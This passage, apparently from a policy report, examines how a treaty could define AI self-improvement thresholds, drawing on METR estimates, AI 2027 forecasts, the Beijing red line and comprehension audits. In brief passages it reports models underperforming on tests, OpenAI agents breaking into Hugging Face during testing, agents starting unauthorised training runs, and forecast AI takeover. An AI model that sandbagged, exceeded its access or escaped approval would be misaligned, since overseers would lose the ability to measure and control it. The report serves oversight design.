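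The earlier pace is uncertain too. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to 2018–2024. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it has no models of its own from the first part of that period. Measured against the policy's baseline, METR's figure of 1.9 would become about 2.3 if progress in METR's comparison period was 20% faster than the 2018–2024 average, or about 1.5 if it was 20% slower. According to Infobae, METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

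METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the increase. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but that METR doesn't think they can explain why it has lasted. Based on this, METR estimates that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the increase.

Even if both of METR's central figures are exactly right, it isn't obvious what they imply for the threshold. A pace of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72. By this method, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 before AI's contribution amounted to a doubling. Another method is to divide the actual pace by what it would have been without AI. Other causes account for the remaining 0.18, so progress without AI would have run at 1.18 times the old pace, and AI made it 1.61 times faster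 (1.9 divided by 1.18). A company could also count the whole 1.9 as "about two", since AI was the main cause.

Growth in staff and chips also complicates the comparison with the past. Anthropic had been adding both throughout the earlier period, so the old pace already reflects steady growth. If a company expanded its staff much faster than before, its models might improve faster with no extra help from AI. If it stopped hiring because AI was doing the work, the pace might hardly change even though AI had taken over much of the research.

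A doubling in the measured pace of progress also takes time to detect. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on some index, and each new model typically scores within three points of the trend. If the pace doubles, scores will be only 2.5 points above the old trend after two months, which could easily be chance. After six months they will be 7.5 points above it, which is much harder to attribute to chance. By then the company will have made as much progress as it used to make in a year.

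The real delay was probably similar. If the July models crossed the threshold, as METR says they may have, Anthropic took almost four months to declare it met. With progress twice as fast as before, that equals nearly eight months of progress at the old pace. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company admitted it had not always noticed significant acceleration immediately and might miss it again.

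### Wording that two rival governments could apply

Some of the vague terms in these thresholds would be easy to replace, so "several months" could become "three months". Others, such as "highly performant" and "mid-career", have no agreed meaning even within one country's industry. If the United States and China each had to decide whether the other's leading laboratory had crossed one of these thresholds, each government could interpret those terms in its own favour.

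OpenAI's threshold of one model generation in four weeks looks more promising, because both sides can count weeks. But "generation" is hard to pin down. Companies choose when to give a model a new name, and a laboratory could release ten small updates without calling any of them a generation. Drafters could avoid this by replacing the generation with a fixed gain on tests that both governments accept. They could also use a number, such as 30 points a year, where Anthropic's policy refers to the pace of 2018–2024, to avoid arguments about how fast progress was in those years.

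Both changes would make it easier to tell whether the line had been crossed, but they would turn it into a limit on how fast models improve, whatever the cause. To limit only the improvement caused by AI, the treaty would need a way to measure AI's share, which METR could only guess at even with access to Anthropic's data and staff. A government suspected of a violation would attribute the improvement to its new chips, and its rival could hardly prove otherwise.

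OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has since proposed successive shared capability thresholds, based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI concedes that applying such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

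Perplexity also has technical problems as a common standard. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from the company's internal code. Joint testing might make the values verifiable, but they still wouldn't reflect the gains from reasoning.

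The phrase Anthropic gave up may be the easiest for two governments to turn into a common test. Each government could contribute typical tasks for a new researcher, keep them secret until the test, and have people and AI do the same work under the same conditions. They would not need a history of the laboratory or an estimate of how fast it would have progressed without AI.

The test would measure what a model can do, so a laboratory could still evade it by training the model to underperform. For models that underperform on their own, OpenAI's framework sensibly uses a cautious upper estimate of their ability, but governments would have to agree on that estimate too. Anthropic already found this ability difficult to rule out in February 2026, so a treaty that forbade it might put at least one laboratory in breach as soon as it came into force.

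## Superhuman coder and later milestones in forecasts

Two governments have to agree on a description of a dangerous ability before they can test for it. Forecasters have written some of the most detailed descriptions. The best known come from AI 2027, a scenario of runaway AI progress that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after he left OpenAI, as his co-author Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

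### The four steps in AI 2027

The first milestone is an AI called the superhuman coder. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers. Each copy finishes the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include coding experiments in any researcher's speciality, but not devising or prioritizing them.

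A company with 500 research engineers would therefore have 15,000 copies. Each copy would take two hours to do a job that takes the company's best engineer 60 hours. Together, the copies would write as much code as 450,000 of the best engineers while using a twentieth of the company's chips.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace including compute |
|---|---|---|---|
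| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, at the speed and cost above | 5 times | 3 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 25 times | 13 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 times | about 126 times |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 2,000 times | about 1,000 times |

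The forecast's progress multipliers cover only better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress by its estimate. If the other half, growth in computing power, continues at its old rate, the overall pace is the average of the multiplier and 1. For the superhuman coder, whose multiplier is 5, overall progress would be (5 + 1)/2, or 3 times the old rate.

Only the first definition contains any numbers. Two governments could time a coding job, but they would have no common scale for "vastly better".

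### Where the fivefold speedup comes from

The multiplier of five is a judgement about how much work other than coding would hold research back, because no company had a superhuman coder to measure. In the scenario, the leading company runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30-fold, but its algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold. The scenario attributes this to bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour. A separate forecast by the same authors, on how fast AI would take off, uses a multiplier of five.

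Even a fivefold speedup is a bold estimate, because by Amdahl's law faster coding alone could produce it only if coding had taken at least 80% of the original time. If coding took less, superhuman coders would also have to save time elsewhere, perhaps by catching bugs before a failed run wastes a week of chip time, or by getting the same answer from smaller experiments. That could happen, but nobody has shown that such savings add up to a factor of five.

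The multipliers also determine how soon each milestone follows the last. As a commenter on the AI blog Interconnects restates the argument, people working without AI might need about five years to get from superhuman coders to a superhuman AI researcher. At five times that pace, it would take one year. If the multiplier rises steadily from 5 to 25 along the way, it would take about six months, which is close to the gap in the scenario. If people would need 20 years without AI, the same rise in the multiplier would cut that to two years.

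### Automated Coder and the milestones after it

The group's later forecasts use a different first milestone, the Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

This definition avoids some odd results of the old one. Suppose a company's AI worked 100 times as fast as its best engineer, but 5% of the company's chips could run only 25 copies per engineer. Under the old definition, the AI would not count as a superhuman coder because the company could run too few copies, even though it could do far more coding than that definition requires. The new definition depends on whether the company values AI above its engineers, so the exact mix of speed and copies doesn't matter.

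The change also introduced an ambiguity. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from summer 2026, describes the Automated Coder both as the point where companies would rather fire their engineers than stop using AI and as the full automation of software engineering. The first can happen well before the second. Suppose a company's engineers alone would finish 100 jobs a month, AI alone would finish 120, and the two together finish 300. The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, but keeping both makes it two and a half times as productive as AI alone.

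The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also redefines the superhuman AI researcher milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. The next milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

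### How the dates moved

AI 2027 describes faster progress than its team's central forecasts. When it came out, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion was already 2028, meaning he thought it equally likely to come before or after then. Other members of the team expected it later. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

| Forecast published | Whose | Milestone | Date |
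|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Summer 2026 | Whole team | Automated Coder | Medians from 2027 to 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Whole team | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

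Press coverage made the first shift look like a retreat from a firm prediction. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article, states that the group had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. The group objected to such accounts in January 2026, saying its members had never been confident that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

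Some of the movement came from changed assumptions. The group had been estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive from AI's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the horizon required for the milestone from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

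The November shift was larger and came from new evidence. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up overall progress at least 1.7 times by November 2026. Then METR published its estimates for Anthropic, and Eli Lifland and colleagues calculated that they implied a speedup of that size, which they put five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a statement quoted by Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The team also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

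The team reached its new dates for the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in Anthropic's shares of automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
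| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | Median February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because the methods rely heavily on information about the same company, Anthropic. Much of that information is Anthropic's own reporting or METR's interpretation of non-public evidence.

The earliest date is also the least reliable. The full model had given the November speedup a very low probability, and keeping only the runs that match it doesn't fix whatever was wrong with the model. The team looked for the error but reached no strong conclusion. When the team also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

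Zvi also expects rapid progress, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He would still be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

### Do coding tests overstate real work?

AI does especially well on software jobs that a program can easily check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would complete half of such jobs even when they would take a person years or decades, if they needed few new ideas. It forecast a 90% success rate only for much shorter jobs, which would take a person roughly hours or days. A company that had dismissed its engineers would need the higher success rate, at least for changes to the code that trains its flagship model.

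Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted by Antena 3, makes this point more broadly. He says AI would need many more practical skills to handle the complexity of the real world before a scenario like AI 2027 could happen.

In August, the group accepted part of the criticism. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The group found two alternative measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers, and prefers the second.

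The method subtracts 1 from the speedup, estimates how quickly the remainder doubles, and extends that trend to the level the milestone requires. Suppose that level is a 25-fold speedup and the remainder doubles every six months. If engineers estimate that AI now makes them four times as fast, the remainder has to grow from 3 to 24, which takes 18 months. If they have overestimated and the true speedup is twofold, it has to grow from 1 to 24, which takes about 28 months.

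So the new method depends on knowing how much AI helps today, but no longer on automatically scored tests. Anthropic's staff recently estimated that AI helps by a factor of about 12, in the polls that METR considers very weak evidence.

### Could the milestone arrive without the speedup?

AI might write all of a laboratory's code and still not make its research much faster. An essay on the blog Second Thoughts noted that, by the AI 2027 group's own scoring, AI was providing only 17% of the speedup that AI 2027 had predicted for that date. Overall, events had moved at 65% of the predicted pace, but the essay attributed most of that progress to benchmark scores and data centre construction.

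The authors' side replied that the leading laboratories' revenue, once at 80% of the predicted level, had since passed it. This is good evidence that customers find AI useful but poor evidence about the speed of research, since a bank can pay for coding agents without helping to develop the next model.

METR's report gave a much better answer. METR judged that the acceleration was ahead of the scenario and saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, according to The Indian Express. Some people who expected a small effect were clearly wrong. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He also notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the report that matters most to this dispute.

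AI may speed up research before it can replace engineers, which would be more awkward for a treaty. METR found that people still controlled research at Anthropic and that much of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant. A limit that applied only after AI could replace the engineers would not have prevented that acceleration.

### The step from coder to researcher

A superhuman coder still needs someone to decide which experiments to run. The forecasts depend heavily on how long AI takes to acquire this research taste, which forecasters estimate largely by judgement.

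In a typical run of the group's filtered model, AI's research taste matches a median researcher's by September 2026. The shadow evaluations give reason to doubt this, because agents held on to weak early ideas. However, models are improving quickly, and a median researcher also makes bad choices.

One forecaster who commented on a copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* said his views weren't very stable. He first placed his median for the superhuman coder near Kokotajlo's and his later milestones near Lifland's. On closer examination, he decided he was fairly close to Lifland on both, with an earlier Automated Coder and a later TED-AI.

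The team responds by running its models with a range of assumptions and comparing the results with those of simpler methods. One such method extends researchers' own productivity estimates. It doesn't require a forecast of research taste and still gives mid-2028, but someone has to judge what level of productivity amounts to a superhuman AI researcher.

### Why the group would start at Automated Coder

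In its summer proposals, the AI Futures Project wrote that it was confident governments should begin "aggressively pacing the frontier" at roughly the Automated Coder milestone. It uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level appears. Its options include a temporary pause, rules on how companies divide their computing power, and a minimum age for models used in research.

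The main reason is that little time might remain afterwards. In the group's purely illustrative example, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from Automated Coder to TED-AI, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Regulation lowers that chance to around 40%. The group thinks time is most valuable late in this period, because the danger is greater then and more capable AI can help with safety research.

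Starting earlier would mostly delay the Automated Coder and add less time after it. It could also reduce the US lead over China, though the group thinks the lead might grow if American companies used the time to protect their models from theft. But an early start would set a precedent and give officials practice. The group disagreed about whether aggressive pacing was already worthwhile that summer, but every member wanted to try moderate pacing immediately.

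The risk of waiting is that governments never act. They could change their minds, or AI could pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that it had reached this one. Anthropic seems to have taken almost four months to declare its own threshold met. In the group's example, a similar delay would use up more than a fifth of the 18 months.

The case for delaying a slowdown until the Automated Coder arrives is weaker for a treaty than for a US law. The group estimates that China would catch up within about a year if only the United States stopped, so the United States would have to save that year for when it mattered most. An agreement that included China could provide years or even decades, so starting early would be less wasteful. However, a long slowdown would leave more and more chips idle or doing other work, and companies could switch them all to AI research if the agreement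 collapsed.

By November, Lifland and colleagues no longer wanted to wait. They called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally across the whole industry first and then by international agreement. They based this on a forecast, as Anthropic did when it declared its threshold met that same day. A government that accepted the same rule but expected the milestone in 2030 might see no reason to act yet.

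### A choice that no company will face

No company will ever have to choose between all its software engineers and all its AI, so an inspector could only ask which it would keep. The answer would depend on details that the definition leaves out, such as whether the company would lose the engineers for a week or for good. Giving up AI would also hurt a company much more if its rivals could keep theirs.

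Two companies with the same AI could honestly give different answers. One might have an old, badly documented system that no agent could run without the 50 engineers who know it. The other might have clean code and 2,000 engineers doing routine work. Neither would have much reason to answer honestly if a yes would force it to slow down.

The superhuman coder would be easier to inspect. Inspectors could count the copies, time their work and check how many chips they used. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. That would meet the requirement for the number of copies at a company with up to 1,000 research engineers, but it doesn't measure the agents' speed or quality. The bigger drawback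 is that a laboratory whose AI coded ten times as fast as its best engineer would be far below the line and might already be improving its models dangerously fast.

### Observable substitutes

The closest substitute for the thought experiment would be a test like the secret one for an entry-level researcher, but with software jobs from AI research. A team of engineers without AI and an AI working alone would each do the same jobs. The AI would pass if it produced at least as much acceptable work as the team and succeeded on, say, 90% of the jobs.

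Some of these jobs should be hard to score automatically, such as reorganising training code so that another team can build on it months later. Otherwise the test would have the same weakness as coding benchmarks. The test would also need engineers who still work well without AI, and METR's difficulty in recruiting developers for its experiments suggests that such engineers will become harder to find.

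Inspectors could supplement the test with trials inside the laboratory. For two weeks, randomly chosen teams would work without AI, while AI agents maintained some less critical systems with no engineer available. The laboratory would record the jobs finished, the failures and the repairs needed afterwards. Unplanned AI outages would provide similar evidence without a trial. A short trial can't show what happens after a year without people who understand the code, so it would tend to understate the need for engineers.

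Routine records could show a change between tests. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 agent-workdays for every human workday in November, up from the 3.1 it reported for August. They also cite Anthropic's statement that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people. A fall in that share could mean that agents need less help, or just that people have stopped checking their work. The share could also rise just because staff launch more agents than they can answer.

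A better record for this purpose would be the share of important code changes that no person wrote, corrected or read. Inspectors could check this share by picking changes at random and asking the responsible engineers to explain them. If engineers could no longer explain most of the code they had approved, the laboratory would be relying on AI for its engineering, whatever its executives said they preferred.

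The AI Futures Project's own proposals suggest another substitute, a capability score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index with some private tests added. Auditors would test internal models as well as public ones. To catch a company that trained its AI to do badly on the tests, they could train the model further on research tasks and see whether its score jumped. They could also use other AI systems to search the company's work for signs of such training.

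Governments would have to choose a score below the Automated Coder milestone, and nobody yet knows what that score should be. They could calibrate it by giving several existing models the paired test and looking for the score at which AI working alone begins to approach the engineers' performance. The result would apply only to the models and tools they had tested. With research software that lets the same model do much more, as Locus did on PostTrainBench, a laboratory could pass the milestone while the model's score stayed the same.

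## The rule that no AI may improve itself without human approval

In 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed a rule that depends on what people have agreed to let an AI do. Unlike capability scores and forecasting milestones, it does not require governments to measure how good the AI is. The scientists were meeting in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of talks about catastrophic risks from AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. Under the first, no AI "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies as well as "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

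### From Beijing to the United Nations

Twenty-four people signed the statement. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, they included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance also signed, but the statement is not binding and does not commit their companies to anything. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The officials expressed enthusiasm, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

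The signatories wanted developers to bear the burden of proof. A later statement from the same dialogues, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, calls for developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross lines like these.

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two civil-society groups launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Xue and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. One of the campaign's examples of a red line is a version of the Beijing rule, though the campaign doesn't endorse any particular line.

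*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) paraphrases the rule so that it also covers an AI that improves other AI systems. The campaign uses two more versions of the rule on its website.

| Version | What AI must not do alone | What people must provide |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability | Explicit approval and assistance |
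| Clymer and colleagues | Improve itself or other AI systems | Explicit approval and assistance |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, example | Replicate or significantly improve itself | Explicit authorisation |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, summary of the Beijing statement | Replicate or evolve | Oversight |

These differences would matter in a treaty. If AI did all the research at a laboratory and a person authorised each new model, the laboratory would satisfy the campaign's example but breach the Beijing version, which also requires people to help with the improvement.

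### What counts as improving

Suppose that, in the attention project, Claude writes the code that lets its successor skip comparisons. Claude also writes practice questions about long documents and grades the new model's answers during training. All of this helps create a more capable system. If each step needs approval, people would have to approve almost everything a leading laboratory does, including every grade used to adjust the model during training. If only the finished model needs approval, AI could do all the work between one generation's approval and the next.

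The word "significantly" in the campaign's rule would exempt small changes, but these add up. A hundred successive gains of 1% multiply the starting level by about 2.7.

The phrase "similar or greater abilities" leaves another gap. In the Anthropic study of ten known faults, agents trained small models, and a copy of Claude decided which methods could run. Those models were weaker than Claude, so on a literal reading the rule would not have required human approval. But a laboratory could later use the best methods on Claude's successor.

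The Beijing line also applies to what an AI is "able to" do, whether or not it does it. A laboratory would breach the line if its agents had the passwords and chips to start a major training run on their own. This makes the rule stricter but also easier to enforce, since inspectors can check permissions. But checking permissions isn't enough if an AI can get around them, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them.

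### Approval and assistance

The statement doesn't specify whose approval counts or how much that person must know. The word "explicit" rules out approval by silence, but a manager could still explicitly approve a category of work in advance, such as every experiment that uses fewer than 1,000 chip-hours.

People who must approve each piece of work separately soon have very little time for any of them. Fortune reported a rate of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday at OpenAI in August 2026. At that rate, a researcher who spent two hours a day checking this work would have had about 39 minutes per agent-workday. Someone who spent an entire eight-hour day overseeing 200 agents would have less than two and a half minutes for each.

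"Assistance" seems to require that people do part of the work. This would stop a laboratory from having AI develop a whole model and a person merely sign off at the end. But the statement sets no minimum, so a lawyer could argue that typing the request or supplying the chips is assistance. The engineer who gave Claude access to the crashing cluster did little more than that.

### How a laboratory could comply without understanding

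Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional case that Claude Fable drafted and they edited. In it, a five-person team runs a system that trains many variants of a model, combines their scores for accuracy, reliability and safety, and sends the best variant to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the system's code. A person reviewed every change, and all the automatic checks passed.

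An auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early. The team lead says the system excludes it, but a colleague checks the code and finds that the system replaces any missing score with the median of the completed runs. A variant that crashed before its safety test would therefore get the median safety score and could still rank first. The auditor asks whether this has ever happened, and the lead doesn't know.

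If a manager also signed off on each winning variant, the team would comply with the Beijing line, because people would have approved every change and every model and written nearly a third of the code. But nobody would know whether the winning variant had ever been tested for safety.

Some real researchers also appear to be losing track. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that staff now have to ask one copy of Astra to read what another has produced. These two anecdotes don't show how common the problem is.

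### Safeguards for automated development

Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". Their paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Its authors come from both Chinese institutions, such as Tsinghua, Fudan and the Shanghai AI Lab, and Western ones, such as Redwood Research.

They recommend two safeguards for companies where AI agents do most of the research and engineering. Staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its models, and should not rely on AI to judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust that AI. The company should also have tools that detect agents misusing its chips, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run. Such tools would support the approval rule, which has little effect if unapproved runs go undetected.

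A company reaches this stage when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. This is a much lower threshold than the Automated Coder. If AI more than doubles a team's output, giving it up would remove more than half of that output, roughly the same loss as losing half the team. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers guessed that their gain from AI was fourfold. Even if the real gain was only slightly more than twofold, the company had already reached this stage, less than a year after the paper warned that most safety practices take over two years to prepare.

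Two more safeguards should be in place by the time AI could rapidly improve enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Companies should promptly tell their home governments about new catastrophic risks, and they should be able to stop people or AI from stealing their critical software. AI meets this threshold if it could improve that much quickly, for example within a year, with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training and help from no more than "a handful of people with generic technical skills".

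This defines "assistance" more precisely than the Beijing statement does, but Clymer and colleagues propose no specific way to measure whether AI has reached the threshold. They call both their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They also don't explain how an outsider could check that staff understand what they are supposed to.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues proposed such a check in October 2026. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, had attended the Beijing meeting. They argue that people cannot meaningfully approve what they do not understand, and they want independent auditors to question researchers about their own work.

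Each audit covers one "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or the conclusion of an experiment. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted the results are accountable for all of it, however much AI did.

Auditors inside the company would choose contributions that seem important or new, or that show signs of careless review. They would pick others at random to track trends fairly. They would prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes at short notice. Researchers could use AI to find a file but not to answer a question. The auditors would try to find out what people understood when they approved the work, so cramming beforehand would not help much.

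How much the team must understand depends on the subject:

| Required understanding | What it covers | Example from the attention project |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Design, the behaviour of the code, and how the team made its decisions | Which comparisons the model skips, and why the team rejected other patterns |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | The new models miss isolated facts, and the team ran further tests to investigate |
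| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | Nobody has to explain what inside the network makes it miss them |

No single person has to know everything, but for every important aspect at least one member of the team must be able to answer.

If a team fails, the company has to stop releasing any system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team fixes the problem and the auditors confirm it. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. A team that puts off the meeting for too long faces the same restrictions as one that fails, until it meets. Individuals would face no punishment, because fear of it would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

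A team can pass an audit even if its science is poor. In a second fictional case, an engineer gets a strange test result, runs the test again and relies on the second result without being able to justify discarding the first. The team passes, with recommendations, because the engineer can explain what happened. The audit therefore makes approval more than a formality, but a pass doesn't mean that the approved model is safe.

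### Evidence from open-source projects

No leading laboratory publishes figures on how well its staff understand the work AI does, so Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in 2,135 public software repositories run by AI organisations. They compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026.

The median amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by 183%. Reviewers still looked at about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early 2024 level for these changes, and to 36% for changes that showed signs of AI use. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share with any human review fell from about half to less than 30%, though the drop was smaller among projects active throughout.

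Reviewers may be giving about as much attention as before but spreading it over more code. Contributors with signs of AI use submitted about three times as much code, and three times 36% is close to the original number of comments. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples. Fewer comments might also mean that the code has improved or that AI reviewers now catch the simple mistakes first. The study doesn't show how carefully people read code inside Anthropic or OpenAI, where incentives and tools differ.

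### Objections and replies

The cost of audits is a smaller problem than it first appears. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff time, excluding setup. Finding qualified auditors may be harder than finding the money, since auditors would need as much technical knowledge as the people they question. Bodkin and colleagues admit that few independent organisations have that expertise and that those few depend on the laboratories' voluntary cooperation.

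Random audits are good at detecting poor understanding if it is common. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. But random audits are likely to miss a single dangerous change. With 1,000 contributions, 22 audits have only about a 2% chance of picking it. Under the proposal, the main target is a widespread loss of understanding, and auditors should use warning signs to find rarer failures.

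The audits could also leak secrets, since an auditor who can question a team about a new training method knows enough to describe it to a competitor. Under the proposal, audit reports would be as confidential as the work itself, and the public would see only redacted versions. That may be enough within one country. In a treaty between the United States and China, neither would want the other's auditors in its laboratories. Each could audit its own laboratories and share only the grades, but the other would have to take them on trust.

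Another objection is that nobody fully understands modern AI models, so everyone should fail a test of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues answer that researchers need only understand deep learning as well as others in their industry do. They must also understand the design and the code, which people have traditionally been able to explain. This seems reasonable now, but the standard for understanding models could fall if the whole industry came to understand them less.

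AI might also discover a method that works but that no person can understand. Some researchers would let other AI systems check such a method. Bodkin and colleagues would require humans to understand it until someone makes a strong case that AI review is safe enough. This requirement could mean giving up a useful discovery, and a country that did so would want to know that its rivals had done the same.

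The proposal is still untested. Even if every team passed a pilot, the result would be hard to interpret, because the researchers might understand their work well or the questions might be too easy.

### OpenAI's conditional position

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI gave its position on the extreme case, fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, defined this as AI systems independently driving "successive generations of increasingly capable AI". Lehane wrote that it is not happening today and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

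The rule is a condition, not a permanent ban, and OpenAI is working towards meeting it. The company's alignment blog, *Hello World*, describes research on how to safely develop AI capable of recursive self-improvement. Pachocki wrote in an essay for OpenAI that he strongly expects the current speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement, and called for "extreme caution".

OpenAI's wording also permits more than the Beijing line does. If AI did all the research and a person approved each new generation, OpenAI could argue that the AI was not driving the process independently. The company says it aims to build automated researchers that work under human supervision, so the strength of its commitment depends on what that supervision involves.

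Lehane called on governments to agree on ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and on "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. In a later post, reported by Mint, OpenAI said the United States should lead work on international standards. It wrote that the decision to proceed must also depend on informed democratic choices, and warned that people could end up overseeing "research processes they no longer understand". Comprehension audits are meant to detect this danger, but neither post proposes a test of human understanding.

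### A limit on automation or on how people work

As written, the Beijing rule mostly limits how research is done, rather than how much of it AI does. If approval requires understanding, a laboratory where AI does 95% of the research and people can explain every important result would comply, while one where AI does 30% and managers approve it unread would not. No level on Epoch's scale would separate the two this way, since even work that AI "leads" can meet the rule or break it.

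The word "assistance" could turn the rule into a limit on automation, but only if a treaty reserved specific work for people, such as choosing the research questions and deciding how to divide the chips. Otherwise, laboratories could reduce human assistance to a formality as AI improved. The campaign's version of the rule doesn't require assistance at all.

Requiring researchers to understand the work they approve would also limit the pace of research, even with no cap on AI's share of the work. Suppose 500 researchers can each spend ten hours a week studying what AI has done, and each contribution takes 20 hours to understand. They can properly approve 250 contributions a week, whether the laboratory runs a thousand agents or a million. Better explanations would raise that number if they were accurate. A laboratory under pressure to move faster could instead approve work it hadn't understood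 and hope that the auditors chose other work to check.

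## Limits on computing power, research topics and the age of models

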